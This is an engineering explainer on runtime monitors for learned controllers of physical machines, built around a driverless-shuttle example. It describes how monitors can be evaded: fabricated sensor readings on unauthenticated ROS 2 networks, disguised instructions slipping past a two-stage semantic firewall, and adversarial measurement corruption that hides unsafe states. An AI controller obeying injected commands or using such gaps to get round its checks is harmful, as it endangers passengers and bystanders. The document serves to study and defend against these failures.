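# Runtime Monitors for AI Controllers and Certified Safety Controllers: What Each Can Demonstrate

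## What a runtime monitor around an AI controller is

A runtime monitor is a component that checks an AI controller's inputs, outputs or state while the machine is operating, and can block, change or replace the controller's commands. The AI controller is a learned policy, a program that turns observations into commands for a physical machine such as a car, a drone or a robot arm. The program is usually a neural network, and engineers train it on data instead of writing out its rules. They add the monitor because they cannot fully verify what the policy will do.

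The idea is older than machine learning and comes from both computer security and safety engineering. Designers of shared military computers wanted a check that a hostile programmer could not bypass, and builders of dangerous machinery wanted a simple device that would stop the machine when the ordinary controls failed. A company that advertises a "safety monitor" may have either tradition in mind, and the evidence it would need depends on which one it means.

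### The controller as a policy

Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a literature review by the founder of the company STATE16, writes the controller as a map from observations and a goal to an action:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_{\le t}, g)$$

Here $o_{\le t}$ is the history of observations up to time $t$, $g$ is the goal or instruction, $\theta$ stands for the parameters fixed in training, and $a_t$ is the action that the policy $\pi$ proposes. The tilde means the policy samples the action from a probability distribution, so the same history can yield different actions on different runs.

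The example throughout is a driverless shuttle that carries passengers along a fixed route at 8 metres per second, about 29 km/h. Its observations come from cameras, lidar (laser ranging) and wheel-speed sensors, and its goal is the next stop. Its learned policy proposes a steering angle and an acceleration ten times a second, so the shuttle travels 0.8 metres between proposals.

### Why testing and inspection fall short

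Testing the policy shows what it does only on the inputs that someone tried. A greyscale image of ten by ten pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, can take about 10^240 different values, and a real camera frame has millions of pixels. This count overstates the difficulty, since nearly all of those images are noise that a camera on a street will never record. But nobody has a list of the images that it could record.

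An engineer testing ordinary control software can read the code to work out how it behaves on inputs she did not test. If a program brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than 11 metres, she can read that comparison and infer from a test at 10 metres that it will also brake at 5. She cannot do this with a neural network, because its output comes from arithmetic on a very large number of parameters, few of which correspond to anything she could state as a rule. Researchers can prove some properties of some networks over a bounded region of inputs, but someone must first write the property down, and "does not hit a pedestrian" is hard to express in pixels. The probability that a policy assigns to its own action does not help either. As Or puts it, model likelihood is not a safety certificate, because networks can be overconfident, especially on inputs unlike their training data.

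Even extensive testing can miss unsafe behavior, as it did at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes tens of billions of simulated miles in addition to those driven on the road. Yet in April 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles after a car entered a flooded road in San Antonio. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reported that the software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads.

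A known fault can also persist after an update meant to fix it. Waymo told regulators that by November 2025 it had finished updating its cars to stop them passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after that date, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, and the US road-safety regulator NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix had worked. Waymo replied that it had improved the behaviour significantly and had received no citations since March 2026.

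None of this makes the cars worse than human drivers. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) reports a more than ten-fold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. The figure is Waymo's own, and it is an average, so the policy could still fail every time it meets one particular kind of flooded road.

### The reference monitor

The security tradition begins with *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted users with different clearances to share one computer, and some of those users could write and run their own programs. Manufacturers had designed their operating systems on the assumption that any violation would be accidental. The controls contained errors, and a determined programmer could bypass them.

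The proposed remedy was the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do. The list is like a table with users and programs down the side, resources along the top, and entries such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson called the hardware and software that carry out the check the "reference validation mechanism", but later writers often call them a reference monitor too.

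Security engineers now usually require a reference monitor to have four properties. Anderson's list has three: the mechanism must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for complete analysis and testing. Anderson adds a little later that a proof of the design must verify, among other things, that nobody can circumvent the mechanism. *Multiple independent levels of safety and security* (2005), a conference paper on military systems, uses the acronym NEAT for the four properties: non-bypassable, evaluatable (that is, analysable), always invoked and tamper-proof.

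For the shuttle, non-bypassable means that every command to the brakes, motor and steering must pass through the monitor. If a diagnostic port lets a laptop command the brakes directly, the monitor can be bypassed, however good its checks are.

"Always invoked" means that the monitor checks every command on the route it guards, ten times a second, and that no mode turns the checking off. Anderson allowed programs to run while the check is suspended, but they count as part of the security mechanism and must themselves be tamper-proof and analysable.

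A monitor is tamper-proof if the policy, an intruder, or a careless software update cannot alter its code or limits. If the policy could write to the memory that holds the maximum steering angle, it could raise the limit instead of being constrained by it.

Analysable means that engineers can examine the whole monitor and have grounds for saying that they did. Anderson argued that without this, nobody can know that the check works correctly in all cases, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

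He applied these requirements to a computer of the day, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. This check was small and simple, but it was not always invoked, because user programs relied on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the check off. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because it had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many for complete analysis, and testers had already broken into it several times.

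A monitor for a learned policy can have the same problem. Suppose the shuttle's monitor has one rule, that the shuttle must be able to stop before the nearest pedestrian. The rule fits on one line, but if a neural network supplies the pedestrian's position, that network is part of the mechanism on which safety depends, and the mechanism is no longer small. Much of the difficulty of monitoring AI controllers comes from this dependence.

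### The interlock

Safety engineers developed similar devices to protect against accidental failures, such as a worn valve, a broken wire or an operator's mistake, rather than against an adversary. An interlock on an industrial press keeps the ram from moving while the guard is open. A protection system in a chemical plant shuts the process down when pressure exceeds a limit, whatever the ordinary controller is commanding.

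ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the vocabulary of the ISO 26262 standard, gives a small example of the same idea. A system compares two temperature sensors, and if they differ by 5 °C or more, it treats the difference as a fault and switches to a safe state. ISO uses the example to show that such a scheme can miss a fault when both sensors drift in the same way, because the difference stays below 5 °C. Engineers call this a common mode failure, and it is a risk for any monitor that shares its sensors or software with the controller it checks.

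The interlock contributes an action to take after a refusal, which the reference monitor of 1972 had little need for because refusing to open a file usually ends the matter. When a monitor rejects a steering command at 8 metres per second, the shuttle is still moving and needs another command. A monitor for a moving machine therefore needs a fallback controller, a simpler controller that takes over when the monitor rejects what the policy proposes.

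### Reference monitors and runtime firewalls

Many monitors around AI controllers are in the right position to be reference monitors but lack some of the required properties. A runtime firewall, for example, sits at the controller's interface and filters its inputs and outputs using rules or classifiers. Its name describes its position and function. Calling it a "reference monitor" also makes a claim about the whole installation, which nobody can confirm by examining the filter alone.

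*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a Chinese security company, specifies how software should authorise consequential actions by AI systems. It places the check at an "execution boundary", the last point at which a system can still deny a proposed action before the action has an external effect. In the paper's terms, whether every path to such an effect crosses that boundary is a property of the deployment, so the same filter could be impossible to bypass in one shuttle and easy to avoid in another with different wiring.

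Waymo's cars carry a monitor that can be assessed against the four properties. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that caution is needed because even the best models still hallucinate, producing plausible output without a basis in fact. Waymo describes a separate onboard validation layer that acts as a "hard backstop" and checks every trajectory the driving model proposes against physical constraints and traffic laws, which amounts to a claim that the layer is always invoked. Waymo also calls the layer AI-based and says that it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and penalties. To the extent that the layer's decisions depend on learned components, it will be hard to analyse completely. Its independence is also in question, because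 Waymo writes that the model that generates the trajectories also generates signals for validating them.

So, based on the published description, the layer is a runtime firewall, perhaps a very good one, but it has not been shown to be a reference monitor. The incidents on flooded roads also suggest this. Waymo had described the validation layer months before the recall, and cars still drove into standing water. Either no check covered that case or a check failed to catch it. Waymo's immediate response was to tighten the weather-related limits on where its cars drive.

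### Security and functional safety

Security deals with an adversary, who looks for an input or path that the designers missed and will use it again once it works. Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers can estimate how often a sensor will fail at random, such as once in a million hours, but they cannot assign a failure rate to a person who has found out which sticker on a road sign makes the shuttle accelerate.

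The two disciplines also start from different assumptions. Anderson assumed that hardware would work properly or tolerate faults, that users would be reliably identified, and that the machine would be physically protected. Failing hardware is a central concern of functional safety, but ISO limits its standard to hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour. The 2018 edition refers to cyber security, though according to arc42's *ISO 26262*, a summary for software architects, the detailed work on threats belongs in a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434. A monitor can therefore protect well against burnt-out sensors and poorly against intruders, or the reverse.

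ISO 26262 is the international functional-safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles, and it requires more rigour where the risk is greater. In practice, calling a controller "certified" means that a company developed it to the standard and independent assessors then confirmed that it meets the standard's objectives, often with a certificate from an inspection body.

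Some failures fit neither discipline well. The shuttle's policy might drive into deep water because its training data included few floods, even though every sensor and processor works as designed and nobody has interfered with the shuttle. The ISO standard excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing has broken. An assessor could call the event a malfunction only if it violated a specification, and a learned policy has no specification detailed enough to cover it. Such failures are a principal reason for monitoring AI controllers.

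### The signal path of the shuttle

Within each tenth of a second, information passes through the shuttle in this order:

1. The cameras, lidar and wheel-speed sensors deliver measurements, each with a time stamp.
2. Input checks test whether the measurements are fit to use. They look for stale frames, for sensors that contradict one another, and for scenes unlike those in the training data.
3. The policy receives the observations and the goal, and proposes a steering angle and an acceleration.
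4. Output checks compare the proposal with the estimated state of the shuttle and its surroundings, against limits on steering, speed and distance to obstacles.
5. The fallback controller computes a command of its own in every cycle, in the simplest case to brake to a halt in the lane, so that an alternative is always ready.
6. A selector sends either the policy's command or the fallback command to the actuators, that is, the steering, motor and brakes.

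The last two steps follow a pattern control engineers call the Simplex architecture. For the shuttle to have a reference monitor in the strict sense, the selector must be the only component connected to the actuators. It must also send the fallback command whenever the policy or a check misses its deadline, because a late answer is as useless here as a wrong one.

The monitor Or describes can respond to a proposed action in five ways: authorise it, modify it, block it, hand over to a fallback, or escalate to a human. For the shuttle, escalation can only supplement the other four, because the shuttle would travel 24 metres before a remote operator who needs three seconds could respond.

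A simple output check shows why the checks on the policy's inputs and outputs depend on each other. The check calculates the distance a robot needs to stop by adding the distance it covers before the brakes act, its braking distance and a margin. Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 8 metres per second, takes 0.25 seconds to react, brakes at 4 metres per second squared and keeps a margin of 1 metre. It covers 2 metres before braking and 8 metres while braking, so the check requires 11 metres of clear road.

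Now suppose the lidar freezes and keeps delivering a frame that shows a stationary obstacle 13 metres ahead. Half a second later the obstacle is 9 metres away, but the output check still compares 13 with 11 and passes the command. The shuttle needs 10 metres to stop even without the margin, so braking alone can no longer prevent a collision. Or calls this a silent failure because nothing has crashed, no alarm has sounded, and the system is acting on a false picture of the road. An input check that rejected any frame 0.2 seconds old would have handed control to the fallback with the obstacle still 11.4 metres away, 1.4 metres more than the shuttle needs to stop.

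## Screening what the AI controller receives

One comparison of time stamps would have exposed the frozen lidar frame, but other bad inputs arrive on time and look normal. Engineers therefore put several checks in front of the policy, from low-compute tests on single messages to statistical tests on whole scenes.

Some checks either accept or discard an input, while others pass a degree of uncertainty on to the output checks. Or's method represents that uncertainty as a set of states the machine might be in, and authorises a command only if it respects the constraints in all of them. In Or's example, a warehouse robot needs 0.95 metres to stop. When something blocks its view and the clearance it can rely on shrinks to 0.8 metres, the check rejects the command.

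### Authentic and recent messages

The shuttle's sensors send their measurements as messages over an internal network. Each message carries a time stamp, a sequence number and a short code, which the sender computes from the contents with a secret key. The receiver recomputes the code, confirms that the sequence number has gone up, and compares the time stamp with its own clock. It drops any message that fails one of these checks. If it has no valid message younger than, say, 0.2 seconds, it hands control to the fallback.

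Many robots lack the first part of this check. Their parts often exchange messages through a software layer called ROS 2, which usually runs without authentication, according to *RIPA*, a study of attacks on simulated robots (Dorzhiev, 2026). Without authentication, any program on the same network can publish false sensor data or commands to the motors.

The code proves who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that its contents are true. If a faulty lidar puts a new time stamp on an old frame, the message still passes the whole check.

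### Sensor health and physical plausibility

A health check would probably catch that lidar's fault. It checks the sensor's own diagnostics (temperature, supply voltage, error flags) and simple statistics of the raw data, such as the number of laser returns or the sharpness of the image, against limits. It then marks the sensor as healthy, degraded or failed. Real lidar measurements contain noise, so two identical frames in a row are a sign of a fault. But the designers have to anticipate each symptom, and a camera with a slightly shifted mount shows none of these symptoms.

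Plausibility checks compare a reading with what physics allows. The shuttle brakes at 4 metres per second squared, so its speed can fall by at most 0.4 metres per second between two cycles. If a wheel sensor's reading drops from 8 to 5 metres per second in one cycle, either the sensor has failed or the wheel has locked, and in both cases the monitor should stop treating the reading as the shuttle's speed. The limits must allow for emergency braking, so they miss slow errors, such as a speed reading that drifts by 0.1 metres per second every minute.

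### Agreement between sensors

A monitor can detect drift by comparing two sensors that measure the same thing. Suppose the lidar and the camera both estimate the distance to an obstacle, with independent errors of 0.3 and 0.4 metres (standard deviations). The difference between their estimates has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, so a threshold of four standard deviations is 2 metres. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the monitor makes ten comparisons a second, the readings from two healthy sensors will differ by more than 2 metres about twice an hour.

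When two sensors disagree, the monitor can detect that one is wrong, but not which. It can use the shorter distance or hand control to the fallback. With three sensors, it can take a majority vote. None of these methods helps against a common mode failure, such as dense fog that misleads all the sensors.

Comparing different quantities, such as object positions and wheel speed, can also reveal faulty input. A single object that stays 13 metres ahead of the shuttle may be a car moving at the same speed. But if the kerbs and buildings also stay in the same positions relative to the shuttle while the wheel sensors measure 8 metres per second, the frame is frozen.

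Without such comparisons, false data can get past the output checks, as the frozen frame did, because the controller's commands are consistent with that data. Dorzhiev fed fabricated range readings to a robot controlled by a language model, and in every run the robot turned or stopped as those readings required.

### The operational design domain

The next check is whether the system is operating in the conditions its designers intended. For the shuttle these might be the mapped route, daylight, speeds up to 8 metres per second and no more than light rain. The monitor compares position, time, speed and weather with their limits and calls for the fallback when any of them is outside its limit. It applies written rules to a few measured quantities, and Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) note in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that such monitors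 can be verified and certified.

A monitor can check only conditions that are measured. Dario and colleagues studied a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Its operational design domain required clear daylight and no bad weather, but the data contained no record of weather or lighting, so their monitor could check only the aircraft's position and attitude. The shuttle has the same problem with floods, since a rain gauge does not measure the depth of the water around the next bend. Waymo first responded to its flooded-road recall by tightening weather limits, which can make encounters with floods rarer but does not measure the water.

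### Inputs unlike the training data

A scene such as a carnival float on a dry, sunny street can meet every written condition and still resemble nothing in the training data. Engineers call such an input out-of-distribution. Neural networks tend to perform worse on these inputs, so a detector scores how unusual each input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, use a score of this kind for vision-language-action models, which are policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The model plans several movements at once. Just before its last layer, it represents each planned movement as a list of numbers, the features. After training, the researchers pass the training data through the model once more and record, for each position $j$ in the plan, the mean $\mu_j$ and the covariance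 matrix $\Sigma_j$ of the features. In operation the score of an observation $o_t$ is

$$D(o_t) = \max_{1 \le j \le H} \; (f_j(o_t)-\mu_j)^\top (\Sigma_j + \lambda I)^{-1} (f_j(o_t)-\mu_j)$$

where $f_j(o_t)$ is the feature vector at position $j$, $H$ is the number of planned movements, and $\lambda I$ is a small addition that keeps the calculation numerically stable.

The expression after the maximum is the squared Mahalanobis distance. For a single feature, it is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. For several features, it also accounts for how they vary together. If two features have a correlation of 0.9, an input two standard deviations above the mean on both has a squared distance of about 4. An input two standard deviations above the mean on one and two below on the other has a squared distance of 80, because that combination hardly ever occurs in the training data.

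Seligmann and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction, a method that calibrates it on separate runs. In a simple version, engineers record the highest score in each of 99 successful runs and take the 95th value in ascending order. Another successful run under the same conditions has at most a 5% chance of exceeding that value. *FailureSpot* (2026) describes a threshold that changes during a task, since normal scores rise and fall as the robot works. In *SAFE* (2025), when a score exceeds the threshold, the robot aborts its task or a person takes over.

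The 5% figure bounds the rate of false alarms on successful runs, but not the rate of missed failures. The bound holds only while conditions stay as they were during calibration, so it doesn't cover the changed conditions the detector is meant to notice. *SAFECAST* (2026) studies whether deliberately perturbed examples make detectors more robust to such changes.

Seligmann and colleagues tested their score on two models performing six manipulation tasks on a real robot, with roughly 80 runs per policy. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are real, recall is the share of failures detected, and a perfect detector scores 1. The Mahalanobis score averaged 0.91 on the smaller model and 0.72 on the larger one, with individual results from 0.58 to 1.00. On the kitchen task, it scored 1.00 for the smaller model and 0.62 for the larger,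 with a confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.82 for the larger model. A good result with one policy is therefore weak evidence that the score will work well with another, even on the same task.

Their full system adds a second detector, which raises an alarm when successive plans contradict each other. The two detectors together add only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each decision. The system can still miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because neither the features nor the plans look unusual. Seligmann and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and warn against relying on the system alone around people.

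Dario and colleagues reserve the term "out-of-distribution" for tests on the input itself, and call monitors of the network's features or outputs "out-of-model-scope". They would put the Mahalanobis score in the second group because it uses features from inside the network, so an alarm may come from a strange scene or from an error the network makes on an ordinary one. The distinction matters because a network can process a strange input correctly and fail on an ordinary one.

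Dario and colleagues also measured what such monitors cost. They used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which had appeared in training, and the network made errors on 20.2% of the images. They then put three monitors in series:

- a check of the aircraft's position and attitude against the operational design domain
- a comparison of four image properties, such as brightness, with the training images
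- a test of the network's internal features

Together, the monitors cut undetected errors to 10.5% of images. But they also needlessly rejected 31% of all images, which is 39% of those the network would have handled correctly. Dario and colleagues judge this availability too low for safety-critical use.

The image-property monitor performed inconsistently when the researchers corrupted the images. With slight noise, it rejected nearly all images, including the 68% that the network still got right. With a medium frosted blur, it caught few of the errors, and 33% of images passed the monitor even though the network's result was wrong.

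### Screening instructions

A controller that takes language needs another check, because a sentence can change what the machine does. If the shuttle accepts spoken requests, a passenger should be allowed to ask it to stop at the library but not to skip a red light. The source of the language also matters. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that robots run by foundation models may also read text in the scene, retrieved documents, stored memories and messages from other robots. Any of these can influence physical movement.

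Dorzhiev built a two-stage "semantic firewall" for ROS 2 robots. The first stage applies rules to the incoming text. It blocks messages that name conflicting destinations, passes those that look clean, and sends other suspicious ones to the second stage, where a separate language model classifies them as safe or malicious. If any error occurs in the second stage, the firewall blocks the message.

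In simulation the firewall stopped all the known attack patterns and blocked none of 20 harmless commands. With only 20 commands, that result is compatible at 95% confidence with a true false-alarm rate of up to 14%. Dorzhiev then tried 19 disguised messages 30 times each, and they got through in 58 of the 570 trials (10.2%). The firewall stopped 17 of the messages every time, but one got through in all 30 trials and another in 28, so an attacker who found either would almost always succeed. Each time a message got through, the first stage had classified it as clean, so the second model never checked it.

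The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes a system in which a separate safety model runs in parallel with the planner, without relying on the planner's context, and a judge model scores the plans. The judge is also a language model, so it may have the same weaknesses as the planner.

Dorzhiev's firewall inspects only the channels for user messages, so the fabricated range readings bypassed it. This gap is also common in the research. Liu and colleagues collected 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences, and found that the defences concentrated on actions and runtime protection, with much less work on memory, middleware and the integrity of the robot's picture of the world. They note that these counts measure research attention, not how often attacks happen.

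Even a perfect screen for instructions would not solve older problems, such as collisions caused by an out-of-date map. In Or's warehouse, the robot can hit something this way while carrying out a harmless request like "move to the target pallet".

### Rare hazards and false alarms

A detector can have low error rates and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose a detector on the shuttle examines ten frames a second, catches 95% of hazardous frames and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. One frame in 100,000 is hazardous. In an hour the detector examines 36,000 frames, of which on average 0.36 are hazardous. It raises about 360 false alarms and 0.34 real ones. The share of alarms that are real is

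$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.00001}{0.95 \times 0.00001 + 0.01 \times 0.99999} \approx 0.00095$$

or about 0.1%. If every alarm stopped the shuttle, it would stop every ten seconds. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could afford only about one false alarm in 105,000 frames.

The assumed detector is already good. By comparison, the monitor with the fewest false alarms in the runway study rejected 8% of the good images and caught a fifth of the bad ones. Researchers often report the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, which would be 0.01 for the assumed detector. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors in reinforcement learning, gives this rate as 0 for a perfect detector and about 0.95 for a useless one. Many papers instead report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal input scores higher than a normal one. The best detector can differ between the two measures,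 as it did for one of the benchmark's nine kinds of anomaly.

Precision measured in robot experiments does not apply to the road, because the robots fail often. The three policies in *FailureSpot* failed in 19%, 39% and 46% of their runs. If 20% of cases are failures, 96% of the alarms from a detector with the shuttle's error rates are correct.

When false alarms are kept to a tolerable rate, a model can miss most of the events it is meant to predict. *BATON* (2026), a benchmark from everyday driving, tests whether models can predict when a driver will take over from the automation. This task differs from spotting unusual inputs, but both involve rare events. At one false alarm per hour, the best model caught 28% of takeovers, with a median warning of 3 seconds, the longest the test allowed. For handovers from the driver to the automation, the best model caught 7%.

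Frequent false alarms can also train operators to ignore real ones, as *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. The paper also shows how a lenient test can overstate a detector's performance. In a pilot that compared moments within the same run, the proposed method seemed to improve AUROC. A stricter evaluation matched normal and abnormal cases in time and used ten trained policies per environment. It found an improvement about a tenth as large and did not demonstrate an advantage.

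The usual remedy for false alarms is to wait for more evidence. Suppose the monitor acts only after three alarms in a row. If false alarms in successive frames were independent, the probability of three in a row would be one in a million, and the shuttle would make a needless stop about once in 28 hours. The shuttle travels 1.6 metres in the 0.2 seconds between the first and third frames, so the output check would have to require 12.6 metres of clear road instead of 11.

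But successive frames are not independent, because low sun that triggers a false alarm in one frame is still there in the next. Suppose a false alarm continues into the next frame with a probability of 0.9. The 360 false alarms then come in about 36 bursts an hour, and 81% of the bursts last at least three frames, so the filter leaves 29 needless stops an hour. If real hazards last two seconds each, there is one every 56 hours, and the shuttle makes about 1,600 needless stops for each real hazard, compared with two if errors were independent.

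Smoothing the score also delays detection. Seligmann and colleagues smooth the output of their second detector by keeping 90% of the previous value at each step, so after a sudden jump the smoothed score takes seven steps to cover half the distance. Their Mahalanobis score needs no smoothing, which is one reason it tends to detect failures earlier.

*Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), on monitors for robot policies, defines the detection time as

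$$T_\delta = \inf\{t \mid s(\tau_t) > \delta\}$$

that is, the first moment at which the score $s$ of the run so far, $\tau_t$, exceeds the threshold $\delta$. Raising $\delta$ reduces false alarms, but it can only postpone detection or prevent it. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) applies this trade-off to models that predict how other road users will move. The designer chooses how long the detector should run on average before a false alarm, and then looks for the method with the shortest delay under that constraint. The detector follows the prediction error over time, so it has to wait until the real movements reveal the error.

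### An adversary who corrupts the measurements

These calculations assign a rate to every kind of error, but errors introduced by an adversary who can write to the monitor's inputs have no such rate. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026), a preprint from the company NeuroBazar, works out what a monitor can still guarantee in that case. It considers a mobile-phone network in which a learned policy controls the load on radio cells, and a monitor hands control to a verified fallback controller when the loads approach a limit. Many of the monitor's measurements come from customers' handsets, which an attacker can easily own.

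The model of the network is linear:

$$x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + w_k, \qquad y_k = Cx_k + v_k + a_k$$

Here $x_k$ denotes the cell loads at step $k$, $u_k$ the commands, $w_k$ outside disturbances and $y_k$ the measurements. The matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ describe the network and its sensors. The term $v_k$ is random noise, and $a_k$ is what the adversary adds, which can be any value but only on $q$ of the measurement channels.

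A system is observable if measurements over several steps are enough to reconstruct its state. It is $2q$-sparse observable if this remains true after the removal of any $2q$ channels. Al-Eryani considers a monitor that leaves the policy in control as long as the state stays inside a trigger region. Without noise, this monitor can guarantee safety against $q$ corrupted channels if and only if the system is $2q$-sparse observable. (The "only if" half also requires that the policy can drive the system into the state that the attack conceals.)

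The factor of two is easiest to see with plain distance sensors. Suppose the shuttle has four and the adversary controls two. If two report 9 metres and two report 13, either pair may be false. A fifth sensor that the adversary does not control shows which pair is correct, because removing any four of the five still leaves one measurement.

Random noise is easier to deal with than an adversary. If four sensors have independent errors of 0.4 metres, their average has an error of 0.2 metres, and more readings reduce it further. Engineers can then state how likely a dangerous error is. The adversary in Al-Eryani's proof makes a safe and an unsafe course of events produce identical measurements, so neither more readings from the same channels nor more computation can tell the two apart.

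Al-Eryani simulated this on a ring of six cells that tolerates one corrupted channel, with an attacker who controlled two. One monitor used the estimate that favored the attacker. It never intervened in 30 steps, although the load passed its limit at step 16 and later reached 53 times that limit. Another monitor checked every state consistent with the measurements and intervened as soon as any of them left the trigger region. It kept the load below 60% of the limit. But the attacker could still force the fallback at will, which would let an attacker halt the shuttle at any time.

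The required condition is weaker if the monitor has to determine only whether a limit is near, rather than the whole state. On the same ring, the monitor could tolerate two corrupted channels instead of one when the limit concerned a single cell, and three when it concerned the total load. Measurements out of the attacker's reach helped more. With three trusted counters inside the base stations, the monitor could determine the true state even when all six handset channels were corrupted. The shuttle's wheel sensors are also hard to influence from the street, but they do not measure the distance to a pedestrian.

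Authentication does not replace such measurements, because a handset that accurately reports a condition its owner has created passes every cryptographic check. The monitor then at least reads the true state. In a separate simulation, the fallback coped with a moderate load that the attacker had induced, but not with a large one.

The theorem applies to any system of this linear form, but the numbers come from simulations of one small network with an adversary who never changes channels. The attack also needs an accurate model of the system. When the attacker's model was off by 1%, the manipulation became detectable in 92% of simulated cases. Errors in the defenders' model can lead them to overestimate how many corrupted channels the network can tolerate. When Al-Eryani estimated the model from the network's recorded output, an exact calculation gave three, although the true number was one.

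## Screening what the AI controller commands

The simplest output check for the shuttle is the stopping-distance check from the example of the frozen lidar. Written as a formula, the clear road it requires is

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + m$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\tau$ the latency, $a$ the deceleration under braking and $m$ a safety margin. The latency runs from the sensor's measurement to the moment the brakes act. It has to include the wait for the next check, because a command that passes stays in force for a tenth of a second.

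Suppose the engineers measure the latency and find that it is 0.3 seconds, not the 0.25 seconds assumed earlier. With the same speed of 8 metres per second, braking of 4 metres per second squared and margin of 1 metre, $d$ rises from 11 to 11.4 metres. The lidar reports 13 metres of clear road, but its reading may be wrong by up to 2 metres. The true clearance could be as little as 11 metres, which is less than $d$, so the monitor must reject a command to continue at the same speed. If the fallback brakes at once, the shuttle stops at least 0.6 metres short of the obstacle.

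The result depends heavily on the assumed deceleration. On a wet road that halves it to 2 metres per second squared, the shuttle needs 19.4 metres to stop, but a monitor still set to 4 would accept a clearance of 12 metres. The check also treats every obstacle as stationary. It cannot protect a pedestrian who steps off the kerb 5 metres ahead, because she is already too close when the sensors first detect her. Behind a moving car, the check is stricter than necessary, because that car also needs some distance to stop.

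### Distance rules for traffic

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) takes the other car's stopping distance into account. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. They define the safe gap by a bad but plausible sequence of events. The car in front brakes as hard as $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. The car behind accelerates at up to $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ during its response time $\rho$, and then brakes at no less than $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ until it stops. If the rear car travels at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$, the smallest safe gap is

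$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}} \right]_+$$

where the plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

Suppose the shuttle is following a car, with both travelling at 8 metres per second. The shuttle responds in 0.3 seconds, accelerates at no more than 2 metres per second squared and brakes at 4. Its engineers assume that the car brakes at no more than 8. During the response time, the shuttle may reach 8.6 metres per second and cover 2.5 metres. It then needs 9.2 metres to stop, while the car needs 4 metres. The safe gap is therefore 7.7 metres. For a stationary obstacle, the same formula gives 11.7 metres.

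The model also includes rules for when the gap becomes too short, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the proper response. During the response time, the rear car may do anything except exceed its acceleration limit. After that, it must brake at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped, it must not set off until the gap is safe.

They prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car in front. A collision cannot happen while the gap is safe, so the proof only has to cover the periods that begin when a safe gap becomes unsafe. At that moment the gap still equals $d_{\min}$, which by definition is enough for the proper response to end without contact. Each later period begins in the same way, so the argument covers the whole journey. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) repeats the proof for motion along the lane in KeYmaera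 X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous movement. It also uses the same model to derive monitors that check whether simulated cars move as the model assumes.

In traffic with many cars, the monitor calculates an acceleration limit for each nearby car and applies the lowest. This works because the proper response never requires a car to speed up. If a car had to accelerate whenever another approached fast from behind, that requirement could conflict with the need to brake for the car in front.

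The proof fails when another driver exceeds the assumed limits. If the car in front brakes at 10 metres per second squared, it stops in 3.2 metres instead of 4. In the worst case, a shuttle that kept exactly the required gap would then hit it at about 2.5 metres per second. Engineers can prevent this by assuming harder braking, but if they assume no limit on braking, the formula treats every car as stationary and the shuttle holds up traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, since setting them means deciding what drivers may expect of one another.

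Errors about the shuttle have larger effects. If the shuttle can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs a gap 3.1 metres longer than the formula gave. Overestimating the other car's speed by 1 metre per second makes the calculated gap 0.9 metres too short.

RSS is meant to ensure that the automated car never causes an accident. Even when every assumption holds, the car can still be in a collision. For example, a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot prevent one of them from swerving into it.

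### Control barrier functions

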